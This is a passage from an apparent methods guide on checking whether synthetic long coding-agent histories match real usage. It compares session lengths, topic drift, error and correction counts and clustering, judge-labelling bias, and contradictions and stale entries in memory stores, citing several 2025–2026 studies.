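Some sessions are still open when the researchers collect the data, so the log records only their length so far. Long sessions are the most likely to be affected. One per cent of Zhu and colleagues' sessions stayed open for more than 206 hours (over eight days), so a two-week snapshot would cut many of these short.

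Suppose a log has 100 sessions. Sixty ended by turn 50, 20 were still open at turn 50 when the log stopped, and 20 went further, of which ten passed turn 100. Treating the open sessions as finished gives 10% with more than 100 turns, and dropping them gives 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. A better estimate multiplies the share of all sessions that had not ended by turn 50 (40 out of 100) by the share of sessions observed beyond turn 50 that passed turn 100 (10 out of 20), which gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%.

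This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a study ends. It assumes that the open sessions would have continued like the others. It can't correct for sessions that were never logged, such as the abandoned ones missing from SWE-chat.

### Measuring topic drift

The developer from the opening example asked for a change to the checkout page and then moved on to a slow database query. Suppose she later went back to the checkout page. Topic drift should capture both the move and the return, and a tester can measure it in five steps:

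1. Divide the history into segments, for example one per user message, and compute an embedding of each. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces for a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. Measure the distance between each segment and the one before it. The usual choice is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.
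3. Measure the distance between each segment and the first one.
4. Mark a topic boundary wherever the average embedding of the last few segments differs from that of the next few by more than a chosen threshold.
5. Compare each stretch between boundaries with the earlier stretches. If it is close to one of them, count a return.

Her history has two boundaries and one return. The averages from steps 2 and 3, the number of boundaries and the number of returns are each a single value per history, so the tester can compare the two sets of histories with the same statistics used for length.

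Steps 2 and 3 measure different things. Suppose every message turns the embedding by 5 degrees in the same direction. The distance between neighbours is always about 0.004, which looks like no drift, but the nineteenth message's embedding is at right angles to the first. If the user instead alternates between two unrelated tasks, neighbouring messages are always far apart, but every second message returns to the first task. Synthetic histories could therefore match real ones on either average and still follow a different pattern of drift.

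The results depend heavily on segment size. A message such as "yes, do that" has hardly any topic, so comparing single messages gives noisy distances and false topic boundaries. Blocks of five messages reduce the noise but hide one-message digressions. Including the agent's output also changes the results, because a long test log can outweigh the sentence that prompted it.

The Vendi score, roughly the effective number of different texts in a collection, can depend on the choice of text even with a single embedding model. Luo and colleagues used one model and got 61.57 for 43,956 structured task descriptions but 97 for only 4,000 opening messages.

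The results also depend on the embedding model. A model trained on general text may place all software questions close together, while one trained on code may separate them, so a threshold of 0.3 has no fixed meaning. The tester has to process the real and synthetic sets identically. It also helps to repeat the comparison with a second embedding model and another segment size, and to be suspicious of a match that holds under only one setting.

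Grouping messages into named topics doesn't remove these problems. Baumann and colleagues took the English prompts in SWE-chat, stripped out code, dropped any with fewer than 30 or more than 1,500 characters, and clustered the embeddings of the rest. The 20 topics covered only 47.6% of these prompts, and the others belonged to no cluster. A topic switch can be counted only when both neighbouring prompts have a topic, which would happen about 23% of the time if labels fell independently. The true share is probably higher because neighbouring prompts tend to be on the same topic, but many switches would still go uncounted.

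Embeddings can also miss a change of goal within a topic. In one SWE-chat session, the user first asked the agent to hide a command and later to remove it. The two requests use almost the same words, but the second makes the half-finished work on the first useless. Baumann and colleagues had a language model label such users as "mind changers". These users account for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code and 8.0% of the others. A tester could use the same instructions to label synthetic sessions and compare the shares.

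Topic drift depends on the length of the history. Users have more chances to leave their first topic in 300 turns than in ten, so a synthetic set without long histories will seem too focused even if its users change the subject at a realistic rate. Comparing histories of similar length, or counting topic boundaries per 100 turns, separates a lack of long histories from an unrealistic rate of topic change.

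### How generation pipelines distort both features

The narrow range of lengths in Luo and colleagues' data comes from how they made it. Each history starts from a plan with three to six tasks, and a model playing the user introduces one request at a time. The pipeline discards any run that stalls or reaches a turn limit before the simulated user declares the work complete. The final set has 23,132 histories from about 50,000 initial plans, although some of the plans were duplicates. This filter is sensible for training data, but it removes the long, stuck sessions that would be most useful for testing long-run behaviour.

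*SWE-Journey* (2026), a benchmark with simulated users of coding assistants, ends a session when the number of user turns reaches three times the number of subtasks, so a job with eight subtasks can't exceed 24 user turns. Such a cap leaves a visible cluster of sessions at the limit, which shows that long sessions were cut short. Discarding those sessions removes both the long sessions and the sign that a limit was applied.

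Filters can suppress drift in the same way. *AgenticAI-DialogGen* (Perera, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) uses human-written chats as the source for conversations between two invented speakers. One model writes exactly 30 turns on an assigned topic, a second checks for faults, including "off-topic drift", and a third rewrites conversations that score too low. Human raters gave the generated conversations 97.8% for topic consistency, compared with 64.1% for the human-written chats. The median similarity between consecutive turns was 0.29 in the generated conversations and 0.14 in the human-written chats.

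Perera and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it may be one for their purpose, which is to train and test recall of particular topics. But it is a large mismatch with how people talk. Part of the gap arises because each generated conversation covers one topic, while each human one is a whole session. The checking step also contributes. On a sample of the data, average similarity between consecutive turns was 12.4 out of 100 in the human chats, 24.7 in generated conversations without the check, and 30.4 with it. About two-thirds of the increase was present without the check, so removing the check alone would not restore realistic drift.

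Joining several such conversations into one long history wouldn't help either. Three 30-turn conversations would make a 90-turn history in which the subject changes at turns 31 and 61, with no plan for returning to an earlier topic.

A tester can avoid much of this by drawing each history's length from the reference sample, planning topic changes and returns to earlier topics at the rates found there, and comparing the set of histories with real usage before and after every filter. Histories whose lengths come from the reference sample will pass the length check almost automatically, so the tester needs evidence from other features that they are realistic.

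## How are errors and corrections counted?

Counting errors, unlike counting turns, requires deciding what an error is. Suppose the agent in the opening example edits the wrong file. The next test run fails because the local database is down. The developer writes "no, the other checkout page". Code that the agent wrote an hour earlier rounds some prices the wrong way, and nobody has looked at it. A tester could count four errors, but each is a different kind of event, so a synthetic set can match the real total while getting the mix wrong.

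### Four separate counts

| Event | Counting rule | Trace in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes a mistake | One event from the first wrong step until the problem is gone, including failed retries | The wrong step is there, but often nothing marks it as wrong |
| A tool or the environment fails | One for each tool call that returns an error, crashes or times out | Yes, in the tool's result |
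| The user corrects the system | One for each message that corrects, rejects or reports a failure, and one for each interruption | Yes, but somebody has to interpret the message |
| Nobody notices a mistake | One for each wrong result that still stands at the end and that neither user nor agent has mentioned | None, unless the tester checks the result itself |

Unnoticed mistakes are also system mistakes, so adding up the rows would count them twice.

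The rule for system mistakes comes from *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which labelled 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents using websites and desktop applications. If an error comes back after the agent has fixed it, it counts as a new event. Without a rule like this, when an agent tries the same broken command six times, one annotator could count six errors and another could count one.

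Tool failures are the easiest to count but easy to misread. The search command grep returns a failure code when it finds no match, and a developer who writes tests before the code expects them to fail at first. It helps to record whether each failure was a bad call by the agent, a fault outside the agent, or an expected result.

Unnoticed mistakes can be common. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark in which an agent looks up values and fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. The agents declared 1,074 of 1,350 runs finished. In 393 of those (37%), the grid contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as set. The log recorded these actions as successful, and only the answer key revealed the mistakes.

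Real repositories don't come with a list of their mistakes. A tester can find only some of them by rerunning the tests or having an expert review a sample of histories. In a synthetic history, the tester has to plant mistakes that nobody in the history notices and keep a private list of them. Otherwise the writer of the history may well have somebody discover every error, since that makes a better story.

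### What pushback includes

The best public figures on corrections come from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions from public repositories. In the first release, Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back in 44% of turns. In the September release, the figure for Claude Code sessions is 50.2%, with 45.7% from pushback in messages and 4.5% from interruptions. The rates were fairly stable from January to September, so the higher figure may reflect a wider range of repositories or a change in labelling.

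Baumann and colleagues divide pushback messages into three types. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or redirects the agent. In a rejection, the user refuses or reverts the work without saying what to do instead. In a failure report, the user tells the agent that its output doesn't work. They separately count interruptions, where the user stops the agent mid-turn.

This definition covers more than agent mistakes. "Actually, let's do X instead" counts as a correction even if the agent did exactly what the user first asked. Pushback in half of all turns therefore doesn't mean that the agent is wrong half the time. Pushback can also look much like an ordinary request. Asking for a blue button is routine, but "I already asked for blue" is pushback. A tester who wants to study how models react to their own mistakes should label changed requirements separately.

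Pushback also depends on the type of work. It reached 74% in two of SWE-chat's 20 topics, one of which was user interfaces for websites and apps. It was also more common when users asked for new or changed code than when they asked for explanations or tests. A synthetic set with too many explanation requests could therefore have too few corrections overall, even if its users pushed back at a realistic rate for each kind of request.

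Interruptions also cluster at particular points in a session. In SWE-chat, the call an agent makes to leave planning mode accounts for 0.1% of all tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Users often read the plan and stop the agent before it changes anything. A generator that places interruptions at random would miss this pattern.

### Simulated users are too agreeable, until someone tells them not to be

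*Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, which presents the realsim framework, compared seven language-model user simulators with 1,000 real chatbot dialogues in 16 domains, such as travel planning, health and job applications. The simulated users gave far more positive feedback than the real users, volunteered more personal context and generally caused less friction.

The size of the gap depended on the simulator. One measure was total variation distance, the share of labels that would have to change for two distributions to match. For feedback labels, it was about 45% with GPT-4o-mini as the user, 25–28% with GPT-5.2 or Gemma 3, and 6.7% with UserLM, a model trained to write users' messages. The simulated users all talked to GPT-4o-mini, while the real users had talked to other assistants, so differences in reply quality could explain some of the gap. But UserLM came much closer while talking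 to the same assistant as the other simulators, which suggests that the simulator matters more. UserLM had an advantage, though, because its training data and some of the real dialogues both came from WildChat.

There is less evidence on negative feedback. In the 90 conversations used to check the automatic labels, the labelling model found only 15 cases of explicit negative feedback. The framework also has a dimension called "Error", but this counts users' grammar mistakes, so a match on it is not evidence of how often the assistant makes mistakes.

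Trying to fix this by instructing the simulator to complain more can go wrong. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied a customer-service benchmark whose instructions tell some simulated users how to behave. Told to be "extremely distraught", Llama 3-70b wrote stage directions such as sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote that it was really upset. With such instructions, GPT-5-mini's rate of frustration words rose from 2.1% to 16.7%, and its average message grew from 514 to 1,218 characters. GPT-4o's rate barely changed, from 0.9% to 1.2%.

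Zhu, Tan and colleagues call this directive amplification. They did not test an instruction to add corrections to a coding history, but the same problem seems likely there. Given the instruction "Make the user correct the agent often", one writing model could produce a furious user and another a mildly dissatisfied one. Changing the writing model would then change the correction density even with the same prompt.

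The researchers tried to fix this by giving the model a profile of how a particular real user writes, with examples from that user's messages where possible. An automatic judge compared simulated conversations with the real ones on five aspects of behaviour and found a match 45.3% of the time with these profiles and 24.2% without them. Wording and typing habits were still difficult to reproduce, matching 26.2% of the time. The researchers report that instructions alone could make the model exaggerate a habit, while examples showed it how strong the habit should be.

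A tester could draw the number, type and position of corrections from the reference sample, show the writing model some real corrections of each type, and count again afterwards. Real corrections are often short and indirect ("still blue"), and a model's first draft will probably be longer and clearer.

### Ten corrections in 200 turns

In one invented history of 200 turns, the user corrects the agent every 20 turns, ending at turn 200. In another of the same length, nothing goes wrong until turn 182, when the user starts correcting the agent every second turn until the end. Both histories contain ten corrections, a density of 5%, but a model that takes over after turn 200 inherits a session with occasional mistakes in the first case and one where mistakes have become frequent in the second.

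Several measures separate them:

| Measure | Evenly spaced | All in the last 20 turns | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most corrections in any 20 consecutive turns | 1 | 10 | Usually 3 or 4 |
| Share of corrections followed by another within 5 turns | 0% | 90% | About 20% |
| Variance-to-mean ratio | 0 | 10 | About 1 |
| Burstiness | −1 | 0.46 | About 0 |

To compute the variance-to-mean ratio, the tester divides the history into ten blocks of 20 turns and counts the corrections in each. The first history has one correction in every block, so the variance is zero. The second has ten corrections in one block and none in the other nine, so the mean is still 1 but the variance is 10.

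Burstiness uses the gaps between corrections. If *m* is the average gap and *d* is the standard deviation of the gaps, then

*B* = (*d* − *m*) / (*d* + *m*)

which runs from −1 for perfectly regular events towards 1 for extremely uneven ones. The wait before the first correction has to count as a gap. In the second history, that wait is 182 turns and the other nine gaps are 2 turns each, so *m* = 20, *d* = 54 and *B* = 34/74 ≈ 0.46. Without the first wait, all the gaps would be equal and *B* would be −1, the same as for the evenly spaced history.

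None of these measures records where in the session the cluster falls. Ten corrections in the first 20 turns would give the same variance-to-mean ratio, but the session would then have had 180 turns without a correction to recover. A tester who starts the new model from the end of each history should therefore also compare histories by the number of turns since the last correction and the number of corrections in the last 20 turns.

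Clustering is also hard to measure in short sessions. A four-turn session with one correction can't show whether corrections cluster, so the tester has to join a person's successive sessions or compare only long ones. The frequency of corrections matters too, since a user who corrects the AI in half of all turns will often do so twice in a row by chance. To estimate how much clustering chance alone would produce, the tester can shuffle the positions of the corrections within each history while keeping their number the same.

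### What happens after an error

Two histories can have the same number of errors in the same positions and still differ in what happens next. The agent may repair the damage or repeat the mistake, or the user or agent may give up. A tester can choose a window, such as the next ten turns, record the outcome of each error within it, and compare the share of errors with each outcome in the real and synthetic sets. If the history ends before the window does, the outcome is unknown and needs its own label.

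Repair is common and usually quick. In the runs that Duan and colleagues labelled, agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors without help. The recovery rate was 54.8% on the mainly desktop tasks, where the median recovery took two steps and the longest took 78. On the web tasks, the rate was 32.8%, the median was three steps and the longest recovery took 48. In 172 cases, the agent recovered without visibly noticing the error. A synthetic history in which the agent always apologises, explains its mistake and fixes it in the next step would therefore contain more repair than these runs, and the repairs would be less varied.

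After an agent had recovered from an error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses what worked the first time. Part of the difference may come from selection, because an error type the agent has already overcome is probably among the easier ones.

**Repetition** has a different cause in some models. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models often repeat a tool call that has just failed. The failed call stays in the context, where the model can copy it, and its wording accounted for 83% of the effect. Deleting the call doesn't solve the problem, because the model returns to the context that produced it, and a model that always picks its most likely output will make the same call again. Large models may behave differently, but repetition also happens in real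 coding sessions. In one SWE-chat session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting after the user had corrected it.

**Abandonment** is the outcome that logs record worst. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that one of the most common patterns was an interruption that ended the session before the agent delivered anything useful. But abandoned sessions may be missing from SWE-chat, so AgentLogs is a better reference for this outcome, at least for GitHub's cloud agents.

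### Earlier errors affect later ones

These details matter because errors in a model's history can affect the accuracy of its later answers. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple task. They gave the model a list of words, each with a number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a wrong earlier total did not by itself make the new answer wrong.

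Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of earlier errors rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after an error-free history but got worse after a faulty one, so the length of the history could not explain the drop. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

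Adding numbers is a very different task from maintaining a repository. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, but they note that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

Reasoning does not fully protect models from being misled by errors in their context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, then asked them to check the solutions and solve the problem themselves. On 13 competition problems from 2025, one wrong solution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 87.5% to 81.7%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2% to 90.4%, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B's from 51.9% to 18.8%. The strongest models lost no accuracy on some other problem sets. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not generally restore their accuracy.

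The two results are consistent if the kind of error matters. Sinha's reasoning models could ignore old answers, while Cheng's had to examine failed attempts at the problem they were about to attempt. An agent trying to fix the same bug for the third time is closer to Cheng's case. A synthetic history with ten errors on ten finished tasks may therefore affect a model less than one with ten failed attempts at the current task.

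Pakhomov and colleagues tested newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and varied both the history and the state of the environment. They stopped agents that had stored a wrong value in the grid, edited the history, and let one of the two models continue from exactly that state. They then measured how many of the next few values it got right:

| What the history contained | Values right afterwards |
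|---|---|
| The error, plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The error, plus a note naming it and giving the right value | 66% |
| The error, unedited | 50% |
| A false record that the agent had already stored the right value | 44% |

The helpful note came in the user's role and looked much like a precise correction. So a correction is a sign of trouble, but it can also help the model that reads it. A history full of "undo that" may have a different effect from one full of exact instructions, which is another reason to compare the types of pushback separately. The false record did harm even though it contained the right value, perhaps because it made unfinished work look finished. Most runs used up their 24-step limit, so part of the difference may come from work that the limit cut off.

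A second experiment, with simulated everyday apps, varied whether a change had taken effect and whether the tool reported success. When the change had not taken effect, a report of success lowered the task completion rate from 45% to 28%. When the change had taken effect, a report of success raised the rate from 38% to 49%.

A synthetic transcript can report a repair that the files don't contain. Both experiments point to this fault, and comparing transcripts can't detect it. For example, the model writing the history can easily have the agent say it fixed the rounding of prices. If the tester never puts that fix into the repository, the model under test starts with a clean record and a broken program, which was the harmful combination. The tester has to check that the files contain every repair in the transcript.

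### Allowing for the judge's own errors

A thousand long histories contain too many messages for people to read, so a model usually labels the corrections. The model's mistakes can make two identical sets of histories look different or hide a real difference.

Two numbers describe the judge. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of actual corrections that it catches. Specificity, *c*, is the share of other turns that it rightly leaves alone. If the true rate of corrections is *t*, the judge reports

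*r* = *s* × *t* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *t*)

Suppose that 5% of turns are corrections in both the real and the synthetic set, and that specificity is 95% in both. The judge catches 80% of the real corrections but 95% of the synthetic ones, which are clearer. It then reports

real: 0.80 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 4% + 4.75% = 8.75%

synthetic: 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 4.75% + 4.75% = 9.5%

False alarms among the many ordinary turns add 4.75 percentage points to each figure, making both far too high. The synthetic set also appears to contain more corrections, although the true rates are equal. Counting errors can just as easily hide a real difference, since a synthetic set with a true rate of only 4.2% would also give 8.75% and appear to match perfectly.

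Solving the equation for *t* recovers the true rate:

*t* = (*r* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

This gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 5% for the real set and 0.045 / 0.90 = 5% for the synthetic set. The formula works only if the judge does better than guessing, meaning *s* + *c* is greater than 1. The tester also needs to estimate *s* and *c* separately for each set by having people label a random sample from it.

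Those samples have to be large. At a true rate of 5%, 200 randomly chosen turns contain only about ten corrections, too few to estimate sensitivity well. Specificity must be estimated even more carefully when corrections are rare. If the judge's specificity on the real set were 93% instead of 95%, the same reported rate of 8.75% would imply a true rate of 2.4%, not 5%.

A judge's overall accuracy is not enough to correct the rate it reports, as SWE-chat shows. On 100 messages labelled by people, the judge that Baumann and colleagues used was right 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback. The two human annotators, working independently, had agreed on 94% of messages. If half of the 100 messages were pushback, the judge's accuracy could come from sensitivity and specificity of 79% each, and the reported 45.7% would then imply a true rate of about 43%. It could also come from 90%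 sensitivity and 68% specificity, which would imply about 24%, or from 68% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which would imply about 62%. Testers can calculate the two values from the tables Baumann and colleagues publish of the judge's right and wrong labels, but estimates from 100 messages still have a wide margin of error.

The formula corrects the rate but doesn't identify which labels are wrong, so it can't correct the clustering measures. In the history with all ten corrections in the last 20 turns, a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would find about eight of them and add nine or ten false alarms spread over the whole session. The variance-to-mean ratio would fall from 10 to about 4. The tester can instead have people check every flagged turn and some of the unflagged ones in a smaller sample, and compare clustering only in that sample.

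## How are contradictions and stale entries in memory stores checked?

An agent may reread a wrong note at the start of every later session. Testers can count the pairs of entries that can't both be true and estimate how many entries have gone out of date. Both checks require real memory stores for comparison, but there is much less public data on memory stores than on conversations.

### What real stores contain

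The best evidence comes from ChatGPT, which writes short notes about its users and can use them in later chats. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 notes from the data exports of 80 users, 15 of whom had no notes. ChatGPT wrote 96% of the notes without being asked. The researchers identified requests by words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed indirect ones.

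They describe 84% of the notes as directly grounded in what users said. That figure measures shared wording, and a note can share most of its words with a message and still get the meaning wrong. A model judge gave a more useful breakdown: users had stated 77% of the notes in the same or different words, 14% followed logically from what they wrote, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana, and the judge rated that note as weakly supported. Some of the unsupported notes may have come from uploaded files the judge didn't see.

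Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* covers a larger set of 12,112 notes from 766 users, about 16 each. ChatGPT wrote 99.4% of them without being asked. About 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit, such as building an app with a particular library or learning intermediate Mandarin. Notes like these are harmless, but many will stop being true within a year. The analysis was a first pass, done in a few hours using a model to label the notes, and Garimella warns that the results need manual checking.

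Garimella's labels included contradictions within each user's notes, but the post gives no rate. Dash and colleagues don't report one either, and no published rate of contradictory entries in real stores has turned up elsewhere.

Exports have another drawback besides the differences between donors and other users. Dash and colleagues collected records of changes to ChatGPT's memory, not the contents of the store on a given day. If somebody moved from Seattle to Portland and ChatGPT replaced the old note, both notes could appear in the data but only the new one would be in the store. Counting contradictions in such a log would overstate the rate. The tester with 500 real coding-agent histories avoids this problem by having the memory files themselves.

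### Four kinds of conflict

Two entries can seem to disagree for several reasons. These invented examples are from the memory file of the developer with the online shop:

| Kind | What the file contains | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True contradiction | The tests need a local database; the tests run without one. Both notes describe the same day | One of them was never true |
| Change over time | The project uses one package manager (week one); it uses another (week five) | The first note is stale |
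| Preference that depends on context | She wants short comments; she wants detailed comments | Nothing, if the second applies only to public functions, but the notes omit this |
| Extraction error | She prefers a certain database, although she only asked how it compares with hers | The software misread the conversation |

*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for memory systems, calls the first three static, dynamic and conditional conflicts. Extraction errors can produce any of them, but many of these errors leave no conflicting pair. If nothing else in the store contradicts a false note, the note will pass every check limited to the store.

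The same two sentences can belong to different rows of the table, depending on when the agent wrote them and what the developer had said, so it makes sense to label each pair twice. The first label uses only what the agent sees when it reads the file, which may not include dates. The second uses the whole history and records the cause. If the agent sees no dates, the two notes about package managers get "contradiction" as their first label and "change over time" as their second. The first label is more useful for predicting what the model will do, and the second for finding out what is wrong with a synthetic set.

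### Larger stores have many more pairs

A store with *n* entries has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If 0.1% of pairs contradict each other (an invented rate) and the pairs are independent, the results depend heavily on size:

| Entries | Pairs | Expected contradictions | Chance of at least one | Share of entries that conflict with another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 120 | 0.12 | 11% | 1.5% |
| 200 | 19,900 | 20 | Almost 100% | 18% |

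A synthetic set with larger stores will therefore seem far more contradictory, even if its rate of contradictions per pair is right. Pooling the pairs from all 500 stores doesn't solve this, because one store of 200 entries contributes about as many pairs as 166 stores of 16 entries. The tester should compare stores of similar size.

The rate of contradictions per pair probably won't stay constant as a store grows, because most contradictions are between notes on the same topic and a growing store usually takes in new topics. If the 200 entries cover 20 topics with ten notes each, only 20 × 45 = 900 pairs share a topic. A store twice as large, with 40 such topics, has twice as many same-topic pairs but about four times as many pairs overall.

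Checking only same-topic pairs saves work and reduces false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs would raise about 199 false alarms across all 19,900 pairs, ten times the number of real contradictions, but only about nine across the 900 same-topic pairs. However, this method can miss conflicts between notes on different topics. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. A program that groups notes by topic could put the first under commuting and the second under health, and never compare them. To estimate how many such conflicts the program misses, the tester can have people read a sample of whole stores.

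### Finding stale entries

An entry can go stale without contradicting anything. If the developer moves her tests to a different kind of database and nobody tells the agent, the old note is wrong but still consistent with the rest of the store. The tester needs evidence from outside the store to detect this kind of error.

For notes about code, the repository provides it. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes a search through AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions for coding agents:

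1. A script extracts every file path that the instructions mention.
2. It checks each path against the repository's present contents and its commit history, and flags paths that used to exist and no longer do.
3. Two coding agents read each flagged line and confirm whether it still presents the path as current guidance.

This search was meant to find cases for closer study and doesn't give a rate. It also checks only paths, so it would miss an outdated statement about how the tests work.

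*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) summarises work by Treude and Baltes that comes closest to giving a published rate of stale entries. They ran an existing checker on the instruction files of 356 repositories and found outdated references to code in 23.0% of them. This is a share of repositories, and the share of entries could be much lower. If every file had 20 independent references, a stale rate of 1.3% per reference would produce that figure, and with five references per file the rate would be 5.1%. People write many of these instructions, so the rate for an agent's own notes may differ.

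Notes about a person are harder to verify. The tester can search the later history for statements that replace the old fact, but users don't mention every change, so this gives only a minimum count of stale notes. Asking users to review their own notes would give a better estimate, at least for those willing to do it.

### How the stale share grows

A simple model predicts how stale a store of a given age should be. The software writes entries at a constant rate for a time *T* and never removes any. Each entry stays true for a random time with mean τ, and an entry that is still true is equally likely to become false in any month, regardless of its age. The probability that an entry of age *a* is still true is then e^(−*a*/τ).

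Because the entries arrive at a constant rate, their ages are spread evenly between 0 and *T*. The share still true is the average of that probability over all ages:

(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−*a*/τ) d*a* = (τ/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/τ))

and the stale share is the rest:

stale share = 1 − (τ/*T*)(1 − e^(−*T*/τ))

If entries stay true for 12 months on average, about 4% are stale after one month, 6% after the six weeks in the developer's example, and 37% after twelve months. Notes about a fast-moving project may stay true for only two months on average, and then 30% would be stale after six weeks. A synthetic six-week file in which every note is still correct would be slightly unrealistic in the first case and very unrealistic in the second.

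I found no published estimate of τ for real stores, though some evidence suggests that ChatGPT tends to save lasting facts. Dash and colleagues found that 52% of notes contained information about the user's state of mind. Of those, 73% recorded desires, such as goals and preferences, and only 14% recorded emotions.

Using one mean lifetime for all entries is also a simplification, since a birthday never changes and a note about today's bug may be useless tomorrow. If half of all entries are permanent and the other half last two months on average, a store is 11% stale after one month and 42% stale after twelve. A tester who fitted a single τ to the one-month figure alone would predict 66% after twelve, so it is better to compare the stale share of real and synthetic stores at several ages.

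Updating and deletion slow the growth. These are the results after twelve months with τ = 12 months:

| What the software does | Stale share |
|---|---|
| Never removes anything | 37% |
| Notices half of the changes and overwrites the old entry | 21% |
| Notices half of the changes and deletes the old entry | 23% |
| Drops every entry after three months | 12% |

Overwriting half of the entries that would have gone stale doubles the average time until an entry becomes wrong and stays wrong, so the formula applies with τ = 24 months. With deletion, about 37 of every 100 entries written have become false. The software removes about half of these, and the remaining 18 make up 23% of the roughly 82 entries left. In the last row, no entry is older than three months, so *T* stays at 3.

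If a program keeps its memory store under a size limit by deleting the oldest notes, the share of stale notes is low, but the program has also deleted many notes that were still true. A synthetic store can therefore have a realistic share of stale notes for the wrong reason, so the tester should also compare the number and ages of its notes with those in real stores.

### Synthetic histories change their facts on a schedule

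Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, present Memora, a benchmark with simulated conversations for ten personas. A program decides when each persona adds, changes or withdraws a piece of information, and models then write the conversations:

| Per persona | One week | One month | One quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory operations | 103 | 374 | 1,171 |
| Additions | 68% | 63% | 63% |
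| Updates | 13% | 16% | 18% |
| Deletions | 19% | 21% | 19% |

If each deletion removes one entry, a perfect memory would hold about 51 entries after a week and 515 after a quarter. The ChatGPT users in Garimella's data had about 16 notes each. Dash and colleagues found about 32 per person among people who had any, so one week of Memora contains more than three times as many memory operations as the average person in that sample. The comparison is rough, because Memora counts changes in a persona's life, and ChatGPT doesn't note everything it learns. But Memora's personas also have about 22 sessions a day, far more than a typical user. Uddin and colleagues present the benchmark as a stress test, which is a fair use.

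Uddin and colleagues also show why the amount of outdated information matters. They give a response points for including valid facts and deduct points for using obsolete ones. For the six memory systems they tested, the average deduction rose from 18.2 points on the one-week histories to 29.5 on the quarterly ones, out of a possible 300 over three tasks. For language models that read the conversations directly, it fell from 32.6 to 17.8. They attribute this drop to the context window, which was too small for the models to see much of the information in the longer histories.

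The designers choose the percentages of updates and deletions. A tester could compare them with real use, because ChatGPT's memory tool can add, update and delete notes, and data exports record its calls. Neither Dash and colleagues nor Garimella publishes the share of each type of call.

MemConflict follows 12 simulated users over four years. By design, most of its questions are about changes over time, with an average of 91 per user, compared with 17 about true contradictions and 17 about preferences that depend on context. Tao and colleagues say that people's circumstances naturally change, and that adding the other two kinds sparingly keeps the correct answers clear. They also made health, social life and employment change more often than residence or marital status, to approximate real life. These choices are plausible, but Tao and colleagues don't report fitting them to usage data.

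The mix of question types can decide which system looks better. LangMem answered 50% of the questions about changes correctly, 19% of those about contradictions and 16% of those about context. Mem0's scores on the same three types were 12%, 19% and 77%. If each type counts equally, as in the published averages, Mem0 leads by 36% to 28%. If each question counts equally, LangMem leads by 41% to 22%. A tester who doesn't know how common each type is in real stores can't tell which ranking applies to real users.

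### Filters remove the accidental conflicts

Builders of synthetic histories often plant the conflicts they want to study and remove all others. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026), a benchmark about users who change their minds, uses a schedule to set when a simulated user keeps an opinion, revises it because of new evidence, contradicts an earlier session, or faces a conversation that might nudge them towards another view. An automatic filter then checks the 60% of its 2,400 histories that were written by a model. The filter discards any history with a logically impossible sequence of beliefs, such as two contradictory positions within one session, and the pipeline writes a replacement.

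The filter makes the correct answers easier to define. It also leaves the model-written part with almost no contradictions within a session and the scheduled number between sessions. Real users may well contradict themselves within ten minutes because they misremember something or haven't made up their minds.

In *DynamicMem*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generate 15 months of app activity for each simulated user, with an average of 1,772 events. They first tried to check consistency by hand, but this took more than five hours per user, and the number of event pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of events. They now use a model to find and repair seven types of fault, such as a temporary habit that never ends, and people review only the doubtful cases.

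Repair makes sense for a benchmark that needs correct answers, but a realistic store should contain stale entries, such as a temporary habit that never ends. A tester can keep the repaired version as a record of what is true and the unrepaired version as a source of realistic mistakes. The tester still has to compare the unrepaired version with real stores, because the mistakes a model makes when it invents a life may differ from those that build up in real use.

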